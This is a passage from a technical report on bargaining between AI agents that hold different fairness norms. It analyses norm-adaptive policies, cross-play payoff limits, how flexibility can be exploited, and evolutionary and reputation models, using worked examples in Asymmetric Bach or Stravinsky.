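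Stastny and colleagues report a significant improvement when at least one agent is adaptive. The two mismatched fixed pairings average 0.52, and the four pairings with exactly one adaptive agent average 0.85. Nearly all of the gain comes from improving on the fixed pairing that scored 0.12. When the second player accepts only the utilitarian norm, an inequity-averse first player scores 0.92 and an adaptive one 0.85. The table has no standard errors, so this difference may be noise, but the results don't show that adapting helps where the norms were already compatible in practice.

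### How the score hides who gave way

The score uses whichever norm rates an outcome best, so an agent that gives in completely can produce a perfect score. In the running game, (4, 1) and (2, 2) both score 1, although player 1 gets twice as much from (4, 1).

The same thing happens when one player is flexible and the other is not. Over twenty weeks with two missed concerts, a firmly utilitarian player 1 and a flexible player 2 average 3.6 and 0.9, while a flexible player 1 and a firmly egalitarian player 2 average 1.8 each. Both pairings receive the same score, 0.9. In the bargaining Coin Game, an adaptive first player scores 0.91 both with an inequity-averse partner that does not adapt and with another adaptive agent.

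The score is suitable for measuring breakdown, as intended, but only the players' separate payoffs show who gave something up to avoid it. Stastny and colleagues plot these payoffs for all four games. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found a similar problem with total gains, which can hide large differences in how people and artificial agents bargain. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a set of buying and selling tasks for language models, reports the buyer's and seller's shares of the possible gains separately, so readers can see when an efficient deal is lopsided.

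### Related tests since 2021

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments or trained norm-adaptive agents on larger sets of fairness norms, though later work has tested parts of the problem.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for multi-agent learning, comes close to testing robustness. In its version of Bach or Stravinsky, an agent meets some bots that always choose the same composer and others that switch after every two rounds. In one scenario, the bots always choose Bach even though they play the role of Stravinsky fans. An agent has to accommodate several kinds of partner to do well, but because the bots are trained to follow set patterns, the scenarios don't test whether a partner would learn to exploit that flexibility.

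In research on learning norms, the agents usually have one shared norm to find. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents begin with different beliefs about which rules apply. They converge by watching what others do, because each assumes that most of the others already follow a common set of rules. *NormGym* (2026) places a newcomer in a community with a hidden norm that it has to infer from the others' behaviour and from public sanctions. Eleven of the 50 norms are about sharing contested resources. But everyone in the community is subject to the same norm, so the newcomer never has to deal with two parties who hold different ones.

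Researchers building on LOLA have focused more on exploitation. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent's learning rule itself. Unlike LOLA, the finished rule does not need access to the partner's policy or payoffs. They then trained opponents to do well against the rule, added those opponents to its training and repeated the process six times. The rule ranked first on average in a tournament against established methods.

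However, the tournament did not include a game with competing fairness norms. The closest was Chicken, where the payoffs are (3, 3) if both players swerve, (4, 1) or (1, 4) if only one does, and (0, 0) if neither does. Each player would prefer to be the only one driving straight, but the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare functions all favour (3, 3). A norm-adaptive policy could be trained against exploiters in Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the opponent could exploit it by insisting on Stravinsky.

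Some tests with language models also use games in which players prefer different efficient equilibria. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) proves that its variant of the board game Diplomacy can have such equilibria, and *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) includes battle-of-the-sexes games but pairs each model with itself. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), one negotiator follows an ethical framework while its counterpart has either no assigned framework or a deliberately introduced bias.

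## Why accommodating more norms invites exploitation

Stastny and colleagues gave every agent its acceptance set in advance, so no agent in their experiments could choose its norms to take advantage of a flexible partner. A company that builds a negotiating agent can choose the agent's norms for that purpose. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) model this situation as a *learning game*. The *principals*, the people or companies behind the agents, submit their agents simultaneously, and each principal receives the payoff its agent earns. Clifton and Riché argue that doing well against a specified set of other agents is not enough, because principals choose strategically and may submit different agents once they take this one into account.

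### Firm or flexible

In the running game, a *firm* player accepts only its preferred norm, so a firm player 1 always plays B and a firm player 2 always plays S. A *flexible* player accepts both norms. For simplicity, we ignore the weeks players lose while searching for a match and assume that two flexible players settle on each concert half the time. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 firm | Player 2 flexible |
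|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 firm** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Against a flexible player 2, player 1 gets 4 by being firm and 3 by being flexible. Against a firm player 2, it gets 0 by being firm and 2 by being flexible. Player 2's payoffs are smaller but follow the same pattern. Against a flexible player 1, it gets 2 by being firm and 1.5 by being flexible. Against a firm player 1, it gets 1 less by being firm than by being flexible. So each player does better by being firm when the other is flexible, and flexible when the other is firm.

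Mutual flexibility is therefore unstable, although it avoids breakdown and splits the concerts evenly, because either principal could gain by making its agent firm. The stable combinations have one firm agent and one flexible agent, with payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2). These are the payoffs of the two concerts, so the principals now disagree about whose agent should be firm, just as the players disagreed about where to go.

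There is also an equilibrium in which both principals randomize between firm and flexible agents. Let *q* be the probability that player 2 is firm. Player 1 then expects 4(1 − *q*) from being firm and 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − *q* from being flexible. The two are equal at *q* = 1/3. If *p* is the probability that player 1 is firm, player 2 expects 2(1 − *p*) from being firm and *p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 − 0.5*p* from being flexible, and these are equal at *p* = 1/3. Bargaining then breaks down in 1/9 of cases, when both agents are firm. The expected payoffs are 8/3 and 4/3, which is one ninth less for each player than if both were always flexible. The equilibrium also describes a population in which no one randomizes but one third of the agents on each side are firm.

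By the same calculation, player 1 does better by being flexible when the counterpart is firm with a probability above 1/3, and by being firm when that probability is lower.

The break-even point depends on how much a player's payoffs differ between the norms. If a player gets *H* under its favourite norm and *L* under the other, being firm gains the player (*H* − *L*)/2 against a flexible counterpart and loses it *L* against a firm one, so the break-even probability is (*H* − *L*) ÷ (*H* + *L*). In the running game, each player gets twice as much from its favourite concert, so both break even at 1/3. A player choosing between 3 and 2 would break even at 1/5, and one choosing between 4 and 1 at 3/5. In the random equilibrium, each player is firm with a probability equal to its counterpart's break-even point, so breakdown becomes more common as the difference between the payoffs grows.

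### A limit on cross-play payoffs

In an appendix, Stastny and colleagues give a more general argument that does not depend on these particular payoffs. Take two welfare functions, *w* and *w*′. Let π^*w* be a pair of policies that maximises *w* and is an equilibrium, and let π^*w*′ be the same for *w*′. In cross-play, player 1 uses its half of π^*w* and player 2 uses its half of π^*w*′. The argument covers bargaining problems in which every such mixed pairing is inefficient. Writing *V*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff, the claim is

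*V*ᵢ(cross-play) ≤ min{ *V*ᵢ(π^*w*), *V*ᵢ(π^*w*′) }

Neither player can get more from cross-play than it would get under whichever of the two norms is worse for it. Stastny and colleagues argue that otherwise some player would gain by switching policies, so one of the two pairs would not be an equilibrium. If player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 egalitarian, the limit in the running game is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.

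The players would average exactly (2, 1) if they met at Bach a third of the time, met at Stravinsky a third of the time and missed each other the rest. Using a fair coin to choose where to meet would give them (3, 1.5), so even at the limit both get a third less than that. The limit is also only an upper bound, and both get 0 if player 1 always plays B and player 2 always plays S.

The equilibrium conditions do not quite prove the claim as stated. Since π^*w*′ is an equilibrium, player 1 cannot gain by switching from its half of π^*w*′ to its half of π^*w* while player 2 keeps to π^*w*′. Player 1's cross-play payoff is therefore at most *V*₁(π^*w*′), its payoff under player 2's norm. Likewise, player 2's is at most *V*₂(π^*w*), its payoff under player 1's norm. These limits match the minimum in the formula when each player follows the norm it prefers, because the counterpart's norm is then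 the worse one for it, but not when the norms are swapped.

The formula fails in the following case. Player 1 is an egalitarian that starts with S but switches to B for good if player 2 ever plays B. This policy is part of an egalitarian equilibrium, because a player 2 that always plays S gets 2 a week and would only lose by trying B. Suppose this player 1 instead meets a utilitarian player 2 that always plays B. They miss the first concert and then go to Bach every week. Player 1 averages 3.84, slightly less than 4 because of the missed week, although the formula would limit it to 2. The correct limit is 4, player 1's payoff under player 2's norm.

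The general claim also assumes that a player never benefits when its counterpart leaves the player's own norm for another. This holds whenever each player follows the norm that favours it. These pairings matter most for exploitation, and they will be common if people's sense of fairness leans towards their own interest, as the studies of bargaining impasse suggest.

### What a more robust policy gives up

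According to Stastny and colleagues, if player 1's policy does better than the limit allows and reaches an efficient outcome with counterparts of both kinds, it can no longer be part of the equilibrium for its own norm. They therefore call the policy exploitable.

In the running game, a strategic player 2 gives way to a firm player 1 and gets 1. A flexible player 1 gives player 2 close to 2 for playing S. This exceeds both player 2's limit of 1 and what player 2 gets by complying with the utilitarian norm, so player 2 stops complying. The payoff that makes the policy robust against a sincere egalitarian also rewards a player 2 who demands S strategically.

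Flexible agents can still be in equilibrium, so "not in equilibrium" is too broad a description of the result. In the table above, a flexible player 1 and a firm player 2 are in equilibrium, with payoffs of (2, 2). Flexible agents also appear in the equilibrium where both principals leave the choice to chance. By becoming fully flexible, player 1 loses the equilibrium in which it reliably gets Bach.

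Stastny and colleagues point out that the limit applies even when the players can coordinate through reliable messages, because it depends on what each player would gain by switching policies, not on whether they understand each other. Messages could still help them get closer to the limit. For example, two players who would otherwise get 0 might agree on a fallback worth up to (2, 1) without giving either a reason to abandon its norm.

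Player 1 has some room to concede below the limit. If it goes along with a demand for Stravinsky in only half of the weeks, a player 2 that keeps demanding it averages 1, the same as it would have got by accepting Bach, so it gains nothing from the demand. However, player 1 also averages only 1 with an honest egalitarian. Conditional concessions are meant to use this room.

### When both players punish

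Equilibrium policies can do much worse than the limit if they punish deviations. Stastny and colleagues prove this for repeated games in which each norm has a deterministic optimal policy pair. The proof uses a player's *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff the counterpart can hold it to by always playing one action while the player makes its best reply. In the running game, player 2 can hold player 1 to a payoff of 2 by always playing S, and player 1 can hold player 2 to a payoff of 1 by always playing B. The proof also assumes that each player's minimax payoff is lower than its payoff under its preferred norm, which is true in this game.

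Their Proposition 1 is that some policies maximise the two welfare functions and yet, when they meet, leave both players with no more than their minimax payoffs from some point on. The proof constructs such policies:

1. Give each player a trigger. It follows its norm until the other player departs from that norm, and then switches permanently to the action that holds the other player to its minimax payoff. Two players with the same norm never set off the trigger, so the policies still maximise their welfare functions.
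2. In cross-play, each player does worse than under its preferred norm. At some point, therefore, one player must depart from the other's norm, and the other begins to punish it.
3. The punished player now gets at most its minimax payoff, which is less than its own norm would have given it. So the punisher must at some point be departing from the punished player's norm, and the punished player begins to punish in return.
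4. From then on, each plays the action that does the other the most harm. A player's minimax payoff is what it could get by making its best reply to that action. Since it is busy punishing instead, it gets that much or less.

In the running game, the punishing actions, B for player 1 and S for player 2, are also the ones the two norms prescribe, so the players are stuck with them from the first week. With a discount factor of 0.96, each week of delay reduces a payoff's value by 4%, so a payoff of 1 every week has a total value of 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25. The proposition caps the players' totals at 50 and 25, and both players get 0.

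Punishment matters more when the norms partly overlap. For example, player 1 might alternate between Bach and Stravinsky, starting with Bach, while player 2 always chooses Stravinsky. Without triggers, they miss each other in odd weeks and meet at Stravinsky in even weeks, so each averages a payoff of about 1 per week. With triggers, the first missed concert makes both players start punishing, and they never meet.

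Proposition 1 shows that such policies exist, but a designer need not choose them. An amTFT(*w*) agent, for instance, punishes for a limited number of rounds and then returns to cooperation. Still, a designer whose agent will also face cheats has good reason to include some punishment, and the proposition shows the harm that severe punishment can do when the other player follows a different norm.

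### Flexibility by degrees

So far, a flexible agent has drawn each norm with equal probability. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent might instead give more weight to its preferred norm each time it redraws, but they note that this makes it less robust against a counterpart that dislikes that norm and seldom draws it. They describe the effect only in words, so the figures below are original calculations for the running game.

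Each week until they match, player 1 plays B with probability *a* and player 2 plays S with probability *b*. After a match, they stay with that concert. They match at Bach with probability *a*(1 − *b*) and at Stravinsky with probability (1 − *a*)*b*. If *m* is the sum of these two, the first match comes on average in week 1/*m*, and it is at Bach with probability *a*(1 − *b*)/*m*.

To account for the delay, we multiply the expected payoffs from the concert they settle on by *m* ÷ (1 − 0.96(1 − *m*)). The discount factor is again 0.96, the value Stastny and colleagues used in most of their experiments. On this scale, meeting at Bach every week from the start is worth (4, 1).

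| *a* | *b* | Average week of first match | Chance of settling on Bach | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 2.88, 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 90% | 3.65, 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 10% | 2.12, 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 50% | 2.54, 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 100% | 2.94, 0.74 |

If player 2 draws evenly, the chance of a match is one half each week whatever player 1 does. Player 1 can therefore raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 without waiting any longer, and the players settle on Bach nine times out of ten instead of five. This gain comes entirely from player 2. If both players favour their own norm this strongly, neither gets its way more often than if both drew evenly, and the average wait nearly triples.

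Suppose 0.5 and 0.9 are the only settings available. Then 0.9 is better for each player whatever the other chooses. If player 2 chooses 0.9, player 1 gets 2.54 at 0.9 and 2.12 at 0.5. Both therefore choose 0.9, although both would be better off at 0.5, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. By contrast, when the choice was between completely firm and completely flexible agents, the fear of meeting another firm agent gave each side a reason not to choose a firm one.

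If the players can choose *a* and *b* freely, they go even further. For any fixed *b*, player 1's payoff either only rises or only falls as *a* increases, so its best choice is either to play B every week or to give in immediately. It should hold out as long as *b* is below about 0.96. For example, if player 2 gives way only one week in twenty, holding out is worth 2.27 to player 1, while giving in at once is worth just under 2. Player 2 has the same threshold.

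When both players sit at the threshold, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. The players wait nearly 14 weeks for their first match on average, and their payoffs are almost exactly (2, 1), a third less than the fair coin would give them with no delay. In the equilibrium between firm and flexible agents, they lose only a ninth. The loss is larger here because holding out is less risky, so the players do more of it. Two heavily biased agents lose time but eventually agree, whereas two firm agents lose everything, which deters firmness.

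### Fixed and responding counterparts

Stastny and colleagues also claim that if an agent already accepts some norm *w*, letting it accept others as well leads to a weak Pareto improvement, meaning that neither player loses and at least one may gain. For example, a firm utilitarian player 1 and a firm egalitarian player 2 both get 0, but both get nearly 2 once player 1 accepts the egalitarian norm too. This seems to conflict with the idea that accommodating more norms invites exploitation.

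The claim holds only if the counterpart has a single norm and the agent starts with its own preferred norm and redraws only after a clash. Against a utilitarian player 2, such an agent never uses its second norm, so adding it doesn't change the agent's payoff. Against a flexible counterpart, adding a norm can lower player 1's payoff, since player 1 gets 4 by being firm and 3 by being flexible. This loss arises even if player 2 never changes its policy, and it can be larger if player 2 does.

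Suppose player 1 meets many player 2s. Four in ten are honest egalitarians that always play S, and the other six are willing to attend either concert. A firm player 1 gets 0 from the first group and 4 from the second, for an average of 2.4. If it becomes flexible, it gets 2 from the first group and 3 from the second, for an average of 2.6. The honest egalitarians' payoff rises from 0 to 2, and the flexible player 2s' payoff rises from 1 to 1.5. Everybody gains from player 1's flexibility, so it would look like a clear success in an experiment with these counterparts.

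If the six flexible player 2s know that player 1 will accept Stravinsky, they can insist on it and get 2 instead of 1.5. Player 1 then gets 2 from everyone, less than the 2.4 it would have had if the counterparts had expected it to be firm. Becoming firm again doesn't immediately help, because player 1 would get nothing as long as all ten insist on Stravinsky. It has to wait for the six to notice the change and back down.

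The share of honest egalitarians, *h*, above which flexibility is better for player 1 therefore depends on whether the other counterparts respond to player 1's policy. If the rest are flexible and stay that way, flexibility is better when *h* is above 1/3. If the rest see player 1's policy first and choose their best reply, a firm player 1 gets 4(1 − *h*) and a flexible one gets 2, so flexibility is better only when *h* is above 1/2. Between 1/3 and 1/2, flexibility would therefore look better in a test against fixed counterparts, even though firmness is better when counterparts respond.

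In this example, the honest egalitarians also make it easier for others to exploit player 1. Suppose the principals choose simultaneously, so player 1 cannot first establish that it is firm. Because four in ten player 2s are honest egalitarians, the chance of meeting a firm counterpart is above 1/3 even if nobody else insists, so player 1 does best to be flexible. Strategic player 2s can work this out and demand Stravinsky too. If only two in ten were honest, player 1 might reasonably stay firm, and strategic player 2s would then do better to go to Bach.

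Clifton and Riché tested an agent against an exploiter built to respond in this way. The agent learns a policy that maximises total payoffs, runs a statistical test on the other player's actions to judge whether that player is doing the same, and punishes it if it fails. The exploiter simulates this test and cheats only when it predicts that the test won't detect the cheating. In an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, the agent still reached the cooperative payoffs against the exploiter. Clifton and Riché suggest that the exploiter eventually anticipated punishment and cooperated.

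That agent could defend itself because it had one welfare function and treated anything else as defection. A norm-adaptive agent gives up part of this defence. As long as player 1's set includes the egalitarian norm, a player 2 that insists on Stravinsky is complying with a norm that player 1 accepts, so a better test for cheating would not catch it.

### Agents that learn to give way

An agent can be flexible in this sense without a list of norms. Any agent that learns which action earns the most against its current counterpart will give way if that counterpart is stubborn enough. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove a general result of this kind about *no-regret* algorithms. A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by the other player. A no-regret algorithm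 guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard learning algorithms have this guarantee.

Deng and colleagues show that a player facing a no-regret learner can get an average payoff as close as it likes to its *Stackelberg value*, which is what it would get if it could announce a strategy first and the learner then made its best reply. This holds for any no-regret algorithm, provided the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions would always match or beat.

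In the running game, player 2's Stackelberg value is 2, and it can get this by playing S every week. Each time a learning player 1 answers with B, it gets 0 when S would have given it 2, so its regret grows by 2. Since total regret must grow more slowly than the number of weeks, the share of weeks in which player 1 plays B must shrink to nothing. (In other games the learner may be indifferent between two replies. The proof then has the other player mix in a small amount of a second strategy that makes the desired reply strictly better.)

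Player 1 did well by its own standard, regret, which compares its payoff with what it could have had against the same moves by player 2. Player 2 played S every time, and against that player 1 could have done no better than S. But a strategic player 2 would have made different moves if player 1 had held out, and regret doesn't account for this because it holds player 2's moves fixed.

Deng and colleagues also find that a more demanding guarantee, *no-swap-regret*, offers some protection. A learner with this guarantee could not have done much better even by replacing every use of one action with another, and nobody can get more than the Stackelberg value from it. This protection is of little use here because player 2's Stackelberg value is already its highest payoff in the game. In an arbitrary game, a player has to know the learner's payoffs to find the best strategy to commit to. *Learning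 to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) examines whether this knowledge is necessary. In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the player only needs to know that the learner would rather meet than miss.

In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) had already seen the effect in simulations of Chicken. A stubborn strategy they named Bully earned more against simple learners than any other strategy they tried.

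More recent agents can adapt within a single encounter without changing their trained parameters. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this also leaves them open to exploitation. They first trained an agent in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agent learned to identify its opponent and move to the best reply during the game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned *extortion*, which means behaving so that the other player's best reply is to cooperate on unequal terms, and took the larger share of the rewards. An agent in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* learned to exploit a frozen language model in a similar way.

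In the last stage of the experiment, two extortionate agents trained against each other, and each made the other more cooperative. Weis and colleagues also got cooperation by having learning agents play half of their training games against each other and half against fixed strategies.

We can't assume the same would happen in a bargaining problem. Two players who press each other to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma are pressing for compatible things, but in the running game player 1 would press for Bach and player 2 for Stravinsky. Weis and colleagues studied only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so we don't know whether mutual pressure would produce turn-taking, a win for one side or a long run of missed concerts.

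Two essays on decision theory describe the same difficulty more abstractly. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* concerns agents that decide in advance how much their later actions should depend on what they learn. An agent whose actions depend more on what it learns can make the best reply in some situations but gets exploited in others. For player 1, the relevant information is that player 2 keeps playing S. *The Commitment Races problem* describes the incentive this gives the other side. An agent that chooses by consequences gives way to any commitment it has learned about, so each agent has a reason to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. If both principals in the running game do this, both agents are firm and the payoffs are (0, 0).

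Training against opponents that respond can make an agent harder to exploit. *Learning to Contest* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents share a resource and can contest a free-rider's claim, though contesting wastes some of the resource. On the paper's measure of exploitability, an unprotected policy scored 6. A policy trained against one fixed opponent, which always claimed the resource, scored between 1.90 and 2.24, depending on how much contesting wasted. A policy trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51. The policy trained against the fixed opponent had not learned when contesting was worthwhile.

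The lower scores need qualifying because they come from tests with a trained exploiter, which contesting could deter. A defector committed to claiming every time took more from the same policy when contesting was very wasteful. An honest egalitarian is committed in the same sense.

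## Firm and flexible bargainers in evolution, reputation and learning models

The firm-or-flexible game treats firmness as a choice that a principal makes once, knowing the payoffs. Firmness can also spread without anyone planning it, if people copy what has worked for others. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) asked which kinds of bargainer survive that process.

### Who survives when success spreads

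In Ellingsen's model, agents meet in pairs to divide a pie and can recognise each other's strategies. *Obstinate* agents demand the same share from everybody. *Sophisticated* agents, which later authors call responsive, take whatever an obstinate agent leaves and split the pie equally with each other. Strategies that earn more become more common. Ellingsen found that if the size of the pie is certain, the obstinate agents who prosper are those who demand at least half, and the only stable outcome is an equal split.

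*How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) finds that in this model's stable populations, more than half of the agents obstinately demand exactly half, and the rest are responsive. The share must exceed half to deter a greedy agent that demands almost the whole pie. Such an agent gets nearly everything from a responsive agent and nothing from one that insists on half. If a share *s* of the population insists on half, the greedy agent averages about 1 − *s*, while everyone else gets 1/2, so extreme greed fails only if *s* is above 1/2. A demand for 60% averages 0.6(1 − *s*), which falls below 1/2 once *s* is above 1/6.

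The firm agents therefore protect the flexible ones but earn nothing extra for it. As long as nobody is greedy, both kinds get half, and their numbers can drift.

Dawid and Dermietzel simulated this with 100 agents over 50,000 periods. Agents sometimes changed strategy, copying a more successful agent 99% of the time and picking a strategy at random the other 1%. With only obstinate strategies available, the population soon settled on demanding half and stayed there. With the responsive strategy added, the equal split kept collapsing. In one run, responsive agents gradually replaced most of the obstinate ones. Around period 23,000, a few agents began demanding the whole pie, did very well and were widely copied. Soon hardly anyone was left to give way to them, and average payoffs fell close to zero. The disorder lasted almost 10,000 periods.

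How often this happened depended on how agents copied each other. When all agents updated together every 50 periods and each could compare only five others, demands differed from half by 0.22 of the pie on average. When each could see the whole population, the average difference was 0.03. Dawid and Dermietzel attribute this to fast imitation, which they say leaves little time for a mixed population to develop and helps a new norm establish itself after a collapse.

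The drift should worry anyone who tests negotiating agents only against reasonable counterparts. Such tests do not reward the ability to refuse a greedy demand, so an agent could lose that ability without developers seeing its scores fall.

Uncertainty about the size of the pie changes Ellingsen's result. He found that sophisticated agents do survive in sufficiently noisy environments, but so do greedy ones, and some bargaining ends in conflict. As an illustration constructed for this report, suppose the pie is worth 6 or 14 with equal probability, and only flexible agents adjust to its size. Two agents that each insist on 7 agree only when the pie is large, so they average 3.5. Two flexible agents always agree and average 5. A flexible agent that meets one insisting on 7 also averages 3.5, so flexible agents can enter the population and gain ground.

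Once flexible agents are common, an agent that always demands 6 gets 6 from each of them. But two agents that both demand 6 fail to agree when the pie is small, and average only 3. A flexible agent that meets an agent demanding 6 gets 8 when the pie is large and nothing when it is small, for an average of 4. The population settles at half flexible agents and half agents demanding 6. Both kinds then average 4.5, no other fixed demand does better, and one meeting in eight ends without a deal. Flexible agents survive because they can adjust to both sizes of pie, which no fixed demand can do, but by giving way they also allow the agents demanding 6 to survive.

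### Fair types in the running game

An equal split is the obvious fair division of a pie, but the running game has several fair outcomes. We can still apply the same reasoning to it if every agent is player 1 half of the time and player 2 the other half. A firm utilitarian then always plays B. A strategic demander plays B as player 1 and S as player 2. A flexible agent gives way to both and tosses a coin with other flexible agents. Ignoring the time spent finding a match, the row agent's average payoffs are:

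| | Meets firm utilitarian | Meets flexible agent | Meets strategic demander |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm utilitarian** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **Flexible agent** | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| **Strategic demander** | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If a share *s* of the population is utilitarian and the rest is flexible, a strategic demander averages 3 − *s* and a utilitarian averages 2.5, so the demander again fails if *s* is above 1/2. The utilitarians also do slightly better than the flexible agents here, so their majority does not shrink.

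Firm egalitarians can keep strategic demanders out on the same condition, but they are less likely to stay in the majority. They average 2 with each other and with flexible agents, while flexible agents average 2.25 with each other and so spread until strategic demanders can invade.

This does not make the utilitarian norm fairer. Copying the most successful strategy requires comparing payoffs across roles, which an opponent of utilitarianism may reject. The utilitarian also recovers as player 1 what it gives up as player 2. A company whose agent is always player 2 gets no such compensation, and the norm's average success gives it no reason to support the norm. Ellingsen's obstinate agents make a fixed demand without being committed to a principle, and the model would work the same way if that demand came from a rule of thumb.

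### Pretending to be stubborn

Unlike Ellingsen's agents, the bargainers in Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) cannot recognise a stubborn counterpart. Each of the two parties is stubborn with a small probability *z* and otherwise rational. A stubborn party always demands a share α, accepts any offer at least that good and rejects everything else. A rational party can imitate a stubborn one. If the two demands add up to more than the whole pie, the parties can agree only if one of them concedes.

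Abreu and Gul show that if the parties can make offers frequently, a rational party that offers a compromise instead is in effect giving in. The offer reveals that the party is not stubborn, and its counterpart can keep pretending to be stubborn until that party concedes. So each party in effect only chooses when to accept the other's demand. Economists call this a *war of attrition*.

Suppose party 1 is deciding whether to concede now or wait a short time *dt*. If it concedes, it gets 1 − α₂, which is what party 2's demand leaves. Let λ₂ be the rate at which party 2 concedes, and *r*₁ the rate at which party 1 discounts the future.

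- Waiting costs party 1 about *r*₁(1 − α₂)*dt*, because it receives that payoff later.
- With probability λ₂*dt*, party 2 concedes in the meantime. Party 1 then gets α₁ instead of 1 − α₂, a gain of α₁ + α₂ − 1.

Party 1 is indifferent when the cost equals the expected gain, which gives

λ₂ = *r*₁(1 − α₂) ÷ (α₁ + α₂ − 1)

The formula for λ₁ is the same with the subscripts swapped. If party 2 conceded faster than this rate, party 1 would prefer to wait, and if it conceded more slowly, party 1 would give in at once.

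If both parties demand 60% and discount the future at 5% a year, each must concede at a rate of 0.05 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 0.1, or about 10% a year. At these rates, the first concession comes after about five years on average. A rational party expects only 40% of the pie, the share it would get by conceding immediately. Delay therefore wastes at least a fifth of the pie, although an equal split was available from the start.

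A small chance of stubbornness is enough to cause this. Suppose instead that a rational party 1 always conceded at the start. If party 1 then held out, party 2 would conclude that it was stubborn and give way, so a rational party 1 would do better to hold out a moment longer. By the same reasoning, neither party can plan to concede by a known date while the other still has doubts. Both must concede gradually, and a party that has not yet conceded looks increasingly likely to be stubborn. If *z* is 1%, party 2's estimate of the probability that party 1 is stubborn reaches 10% after 23 years and 100% after 46, by which time any rational party has conceded.

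In this example, lowering *z* equally for both parties doesn't reduce the loss. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as *z* approaches zero, but this requires stubborn types with suitable demands to imitate. A party can gain strength by demanding less. Suppose party 2's stubborn type demands 49% instead of 60%, while *z* stays at 1% and nothing else changes. Party 1 must now concede immediately with a probability of about 63%, and the rational parties' expected payoffs add up to about 0.97 instead of 0.8. A modest demand leaves the counterpart a larger share if it gives in, so the counterpart loses more by delaying. With a rich set of types, both payoffs approach one half as stubbornness becomes rare if the parties are equally patient; otherwise the more patient party gets more.

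### Stubborn types in the running game

In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 gets 2 by giving way and 4 if player 2 gives way first, so the indifference condition requires player 2 to concede at a rate λ₂ with λ₂ × 2 = *r* × 2. Player 2 gets 1 by giving way and 2 by winning, so λ₁ × 1 = *r* × 1. Both rates equal the discount rate, about 4% a week with the discount factor of 0.96. This is the equilibrium found earlier, with expected payoffs of (2, 1). Without stubborn types, there were also equilibria in which one player gave in immediately, but these disappear if each player is equally likely to be stubborn, leaving only the wasteful equilibrium.

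An honest egalitarian is a stubborn player 2 in this sense, and a strategic demander is a rational player 2 that imitates one. Honest believers can therefore greatly help strategic demanders on the same side. Suppose 10% of player 2s are honest egalitarians but only 1% of player 1s are equally committed utilitarians. Player 1 then has a 90% chance of giving way in the first week, and a strategic player 2's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.9.

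Player 1 does worst when it has no chance of being stubborn. Abreu and Gul prove that as one party's probability of being stubborn goes to zero while the other's stays fixed, the other party gets the largest share that any of its stubborn types demands. If player 1 follows a norm-adaptive policy that redraws its norm after each clash, and player 2 knows how the policy works, player 1 is close to this position because it cannot gain a reputation for firmness.

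However, the stubborn types in the model need no reason for their demands, and a party can imitate any type that exists with positive probability. Fairness norms limit this imitation, because a demand that no impartial norm supports would reveal that the party making it is strategic.

The model also assumes that stubborn types accept anything better than they ask for, whereas an egalitarian player 1 would refuse 4 and hold out for 2. Stubborn types must be completely inflexible as well. In Abreu and Gul's counterexample, a type demands one share but will settle for 80% of it, and the details of the bargaining procedure may then matter again. A firm agent with even limited willingness to compromise resembles this type more than the types in their theorem.

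### Bullying a learner

A learner responds to what has worked in the past, so it doesn't need to guess whether its counterpart is sincere. Littman and Stone designed their stubborn strategy, Bully, for this kind of opponent. Bully computes the opponent's best reply to each action Bully could take. In every round, it plays the action that gives it the highest payoff after that reply.

Littman and Stone tested Bully against Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Each match ran for 30,000 rounds, and they averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000. Bully, which always drives straight in this game, averaged about 3.375. It fell short of 3.5 because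 the learner acted at random a tenth of the time and so drove straight in about 5% of rounds, which made Bully's average payoff 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. By the same calculation, the learner got about 1.475.

A second strategy, Godfather, uses threats to enforce a pair of actions that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. It plays its own part of the pair as long as the opponent does the same, and otherwise holds the opponent down to its guaranteed payoff. In Chicken, Godfather earned 2.95 against a learner that could remember its own last action, because the learner could then link the punishment to that action.

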